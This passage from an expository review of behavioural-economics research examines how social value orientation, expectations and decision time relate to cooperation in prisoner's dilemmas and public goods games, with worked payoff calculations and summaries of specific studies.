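In the ten studies that allowed separate estimates, expectation and cooperation correlated at 0.68 among prosocials and 0.58 among proselfs, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is evidence against the goal-expectation hypothesis, or at least the version in which proselfs ignore what they expect others to do. Pure individualists should defect in any one-shot dilemma whatever they expect, so many people labelled proself are probably not purely selfish. Hope of future cooperation can't explain the result, because the correlation among proselfs was higher in one-shot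 games (0.65) than in repeated ones (0.44), although each figure is based on only five studies.

### Why a fixed weight makes the wrong prediction

Expectations can matter even to someone with a fixed weight, because they change the threshold in many games. Take the prisoner's dilemma that Frei and colleagues used, with T = 100, R = 60, P = 20 and S = 0. Cooperating with a cooperator costs a player 40 points (60 instead of 100) and gives the partner 60. Cooperating with a defector costs 20 points and gives the partner 80. If p is the chance that the partner will cooperate, the threshold weight is

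[40p + 20(1 − p)] / [60p + 80(1 − p)] = (1 + p) / (4 − p)

| Expected chance of cooperation | Expected cost to self | Expected gain to partner | Threshold weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 70 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |

The threshold rises as the player becomes more optimistic. Someone with a weight of 0.5 should cooperate if they think the chance that the other player will cooperate is below two-thirds, and defect if they think it is above that. If weights were spread evenly from 0 to 1, 75 per cent of people who were sure the other player would defect would cooperate, compared with 33 per cent of people who were sure the other player would cooperate. In the pooled data, however, people who expect cooperation are far more likely to cooperate.

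*Explaining Cooperative Behavior in Public Goods Games* (Ackermann and Murphy, 2019) analyzes a more extreme case, a player who wants the highest joint payoff. Such a player cooperates with an expected cooperator only if 2R is more than T + S, and with an expected defector only if T + S is more than 2P. If T were 130 in the game above, this player would do the opposite of what they expected the other player to do.

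The threshold rises with optimism when T − R is greater than P − S, as it is here, and falls when T − R is smaller. When the two are equal, as in the 20-cent game, expectations should make no difference. They also should make no difference in the standard public goods game, where neither the cost of contributing a unit nor its benefit to the others depends on how much the others contribute. About half of the 33 studies used public goods games.

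People with high weights also tend to be optimistic, so expectation and cooperation would be somewhat correlated even if expectations had no effect. But that correlation would be only about 0.07 (0.21 × 0.32), or about 0.10 after using the Slider's two-year reliability to correct for error in the measure of orientation. The observed correlation is 0.63, so a fixed weight leaves most of it unexplained.

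### What could fill the gap

One candidate is a dislike of unequal payoffs. In Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013), in *Reciprocity as an individual difference*, the value of an outcome is one's own payoff, plus a weight times the other's payoff, minus a penalty for each point of difference between them. Suppose that someone has a weight of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.3. In the game above, they would value the four outcomes as follows:

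| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 60 + 30 − 0 = 90 | 0 + 50 − 30 = 20 |
| **Defect** | 100 + 0 − 30 = 70 | 20 + 10 − 0 = 30 |

This person wants to match the partner, and cooperates if they think the chance that the partner will cooperate is above one-third. Without the penalty for inequality, the same person would cooperate only if they thought that chance was below two-thirds. A modest dislike of inequality is therefore enough to reverse the prediction.

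Reciprocity would have a similar effect. Ackermann and colleagues define it as the change in a person's orientation when they learn something about the other person, relative to their orientation towards someone they know nothing about. Suppose that a player gives a partner's payoff a weight of 0.8 if they are sure the partner will cooperate and 0.2 if they are sure the partner will defect. Both thresholds in the game (0.67 and 0.25) fall between these weights, so the player makes the same choice they expect from the partner.

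Evidence suggests that weights change in this way. Ackermann and colleagues cite a 1966 study by Sawyer in which people had very different orientations towards a friend, a stranger and an antagonist. Ackermann and Murphy gave 124 people the Slider Measure before and after ten rounds of a public goods game. The number of prosocials fell from 58 to 45, and people's orientations shifted in response to how their partners had behaved. The two sets of angles still correlated at 0.72, so people's ranking stayed largely the same.

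Expectations and cooperation could also be correlated even if expectations have no effect on cooperation. People who feel inclined to cooperate may project that inclination onto strangers. People may also choose first and then adjust their expectations to justify the choice, since defecting feels less shameful if they believe everyone else will defect too.

People tend to project their own orientation onto others. In *Explaining Cooperative Behavior in Public Goods Games*, Ackermann and Murphy asked participants to fill in the Slider as they thought most other people would, and paid them for accuracy. These guesses correlated at 0.63 with participants' own angles, but at only 0.09 with their contributions in the first round of the repeated game. Projecting one's orientation therefore seems to explain little of the link between expectation and cooperation, though people may also project their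 intended choice.

A 2013 meta-analysis of 104 studies by Balliet and Van Lange found the same correlation whether researchers asked about expectations before or after the choice. If people adjusted their expectations to justify what they had done, the correlation should have been higher when the question came afterwards. This is evidence against self-justification, but it isn't decisive, because a player can decide before being asked anything. Pletzer and colleagues acknowledge that their three correlations would fit just as well if cooperation shaped expectations instead of the reverse.

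### When players know what others will give

Experimenters can ask people what they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the rest of their group, so that nobody has to guess what the others will do. To make the answers count, the experimenters pick one member of each group at random and use the others' actual contributions to determine which of that member's answers applies. Projection and self-justification can't explain why a person's answers rise with the others' contributions, because the experimenters specify the contributions each answer responds to.

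Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr introduced this task in 2001. According to Ackermann and Murphy's summary of the results, about 50 per cent of people were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30 per cent gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14 per cent matched the others up to about half of the endowment and then gave less as the others gave more.

Someone with a fixed weight would answer only in the second of these ways. In Ackermann and Murphy's own experiment, four players had 20 units each, and each unit put in the pool returned 0.4 units to every player. The threshold weight was 0.5 whatever the others contributed, so a person with a fixed weight should have given always 0 or always 20. Most people were instead conditional cooperators, whose willingness to give depends on what others do. This is hard to capture with a single angle from a task in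 which the other person does nothing.

Most conditional cooperators also give slightly less than the others do. This helps explain why contributions commonly fall from round to round in repeated games. They try to give a little less than they expect from the others, see the lower contributions, and expect less next time. A prosocial person may therefore cooperate in the first round and defect in a late one without any change in orientation.

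Ackermann and Murphy explained more than half of the variation in contributions by combining preferences and expectations. In the first round of their repeated game, contributions correlated at 0.80 with expectations and 0.30 with orientation, while orientation and expectations correlated at 0.32. These correlations imply that orientation added almost nothing to the prediction of contributions once expectations were known. This effect is weaker than in the meta-analysis, but it may be an underestimate because participants stated their expectations after deciding how much to give, and some may have adjusted their stated expectations to match their contributions.

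Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2022), in *Social Value Orientation and Conditional Cooperation*, found a larger separate role for orientation. They had 250 people play a one-shot public goods game online, state what they expected the others to give, fill in a conditional table and complete the Slider. Both orientation and expectations predicted contributions. Accounting for expectations reduced the estimated effect of orientation by about a quarter, and accounting for orientation reduced the effect of expectations by about a tenth. The two effects overlap, but much less than they would if expecting others to give were only a by-product of being prosocial.

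The 2001 rules classified 64 per cent of these participants as conditional cooperators and only 2 per cent as giving nothing in every case. But the conditional cooperators did not respond more strongly to their expectations than the others did, and the classification had little or no correlation with orientation. Individual answers were more useful, because what someone said they would give if the others gave a certain amount predicted what they actually gave when they expected that amount. Only about a quarter of the participants answered all the questions about the game's rules correctly, so some may have copied the others' hypothetical contributions because they were unsure what to do.

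In *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2023) measured orientation and expectations in a series of public goods games with different wording. Both significantly predicted cooperation, but the wording strengthened or weakened their influence.

### Do prosocial people cooperate faster?

In 2012 Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people who decided quickly in a one-shot public goods game contributed more. They and their colleagues later explained this with the social heuristics hypothesis. In everyday life, where people meet again, cooperating usually benefits them, so it becomes a habit. They carry this habit into a one-shot game unless they stop to think and realize that they would earn more by defecting. If this is right, a person's choice in a single game could depend on how long they deliberate as well as on what they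 want and expect.

Mischkowski and Glöckner (2016), in *Spontaneous cooperation for prosocials, but not for proselfs*, tested whether the link between decision time and cooperation depends on social value orientation. In three studies with 743 people, groups of four played a one-shot public goods game in which the experimenters doubled the pool. The instructions were on a separate screen, so decision time included only the time people took to enter a contribution. Overall, contributions were about 19 percentage points lower at 32 seconds than at 3 seconds. But only prosocials gave less when they took longer, while proselfs gave little regardless of decision time.

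Orientation and contributions correlated at 0.48 in these studies, well above the usual correlation in public goods games. One reason may be that participants completed the Slider after the game and could answer in line with what they had just done. Another may be that the three samples differed in both average orientation and average contribution, which raises the correlation when the samples are pooled.

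Andrighetto, Capraro and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, combined these data with seven other studies, for a total of 5,232 people. They estimated how contributions changed with the logarithm of decision time at each SVO angle:

change in contribution (in percentage points) = 14.95 − 0.83 × SVO angle

The estimated slope of cooperation on decision time is zero at 18 degrees, near the Slider's border between individualists and prosocials. At 7.82 degrees, a pure individualist's score, the slope is about +8, so slower individualists cooperated more. At 37.09 degrees, the lowest score for someone who maximises the joint payoff, it is about −16, so slower prosocials cooperated less. One sentence in the paper states the opposite pattern, but the abstract agrees with the coefficients.

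### Why decision times do not show cause

Each person decided once and at their own pace, so these results don't show what the same person would have done with more or less time. Andrighetto and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that reflection makes prosocial people less likely to cooperate and selfish people more likely.

They prefer the explanation that people decide more slowly when they feel conflicted. For example, in one game, contributing is worthwhile for anyone who places a weight above 0.33 on others' payoffs. A prosocial person with a weight of 0.9 sees this at once and gives everything within three seconds, while one with a weight of 0.45 feels torn and gives half after fifteen seconds. Slower decisions therefore go with smaller contributions among these prosocials, even though the extra time doesn't cause either person to give less. Among individualists, slower decisions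 go with larger contributions, because the quick ones have no doubts about keeping their money and the slow ones are tempted to share.

On this account, decision time is partly another sign of how strongly a person leans one way. This fits the idea that orientation is a matter of degree, since people near the middle would find the choice hardest. People who took longer were less likely to give everything or nothing. But there was only mild evidence that this difference explained the link between decision time and cooperation, and it could explain only part of that link. Some people may also take longer because they read slowly, are checking the payoffs or are wondering what the others will do.

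D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?*, used an allocation task, in which expectations are irrelevant. Each of 652 people chose one of three ways to divide 96 points among themselves and three others. Choosing the most generous option instead of the most selfish one cost 6 points, or 18 euro cents. Slower choices were modestly less generous among people who reported often seeing things from others' points of view. They were slightly more generous among people who reported rarely doing so, but this trend was not statistically significant.

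This resembles the pattern for orientation, and D'Ecclesiis and colleagues suggest that some people notice the effect on others first and the cost to themselves later. However, a questionnaire about feeling concern for others showed the opposite pattern. If generosity came quickly to caring people in general, both questionnaires should have shown the same pattern. Participants also took a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, which measures a general habit of reflection. The tendency to see things from others' points of view did not detectably change the link between scores on this test and generosity, so the pattern for decision time may not extend to reflection in general.

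To test whether thinking changes cooperation, researchers must randomly assign who gets time to think. These experiments have given mixed results. Johannesson, Tinghög and colleagues (2020) note that key findings in favour of intuitive cooperation failed to replicate in preregistered studies, although earlier meta-analyses reported an overall effect. Capraro (2023), in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, reviews a wider range of experiments and concludes that intuition favours self-preservation. When people decide quickly, they avoid being harmed, avoid harming others and resist being worse off, which could lead them to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

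In 2020, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested time pressure and found no average effect on cooperation, but some signs that the effect depended on a person's social preferences. Bilancini and colleagues adapted their method in a second experiment, with 504 people. One group lost part of a bonus for every second they took. The other had to write down a reason for their contribution before entering it. The hurried group gave 13.5 of their 20 points on average and the group that wrote a reason gave 15.6, the opposite of what the social heuristics hypothesis implies. Having to give a reason may have made people want to look generous, so the difference may not be due to extra thought alone. Orientation predicted contributions about equally well in both groups.
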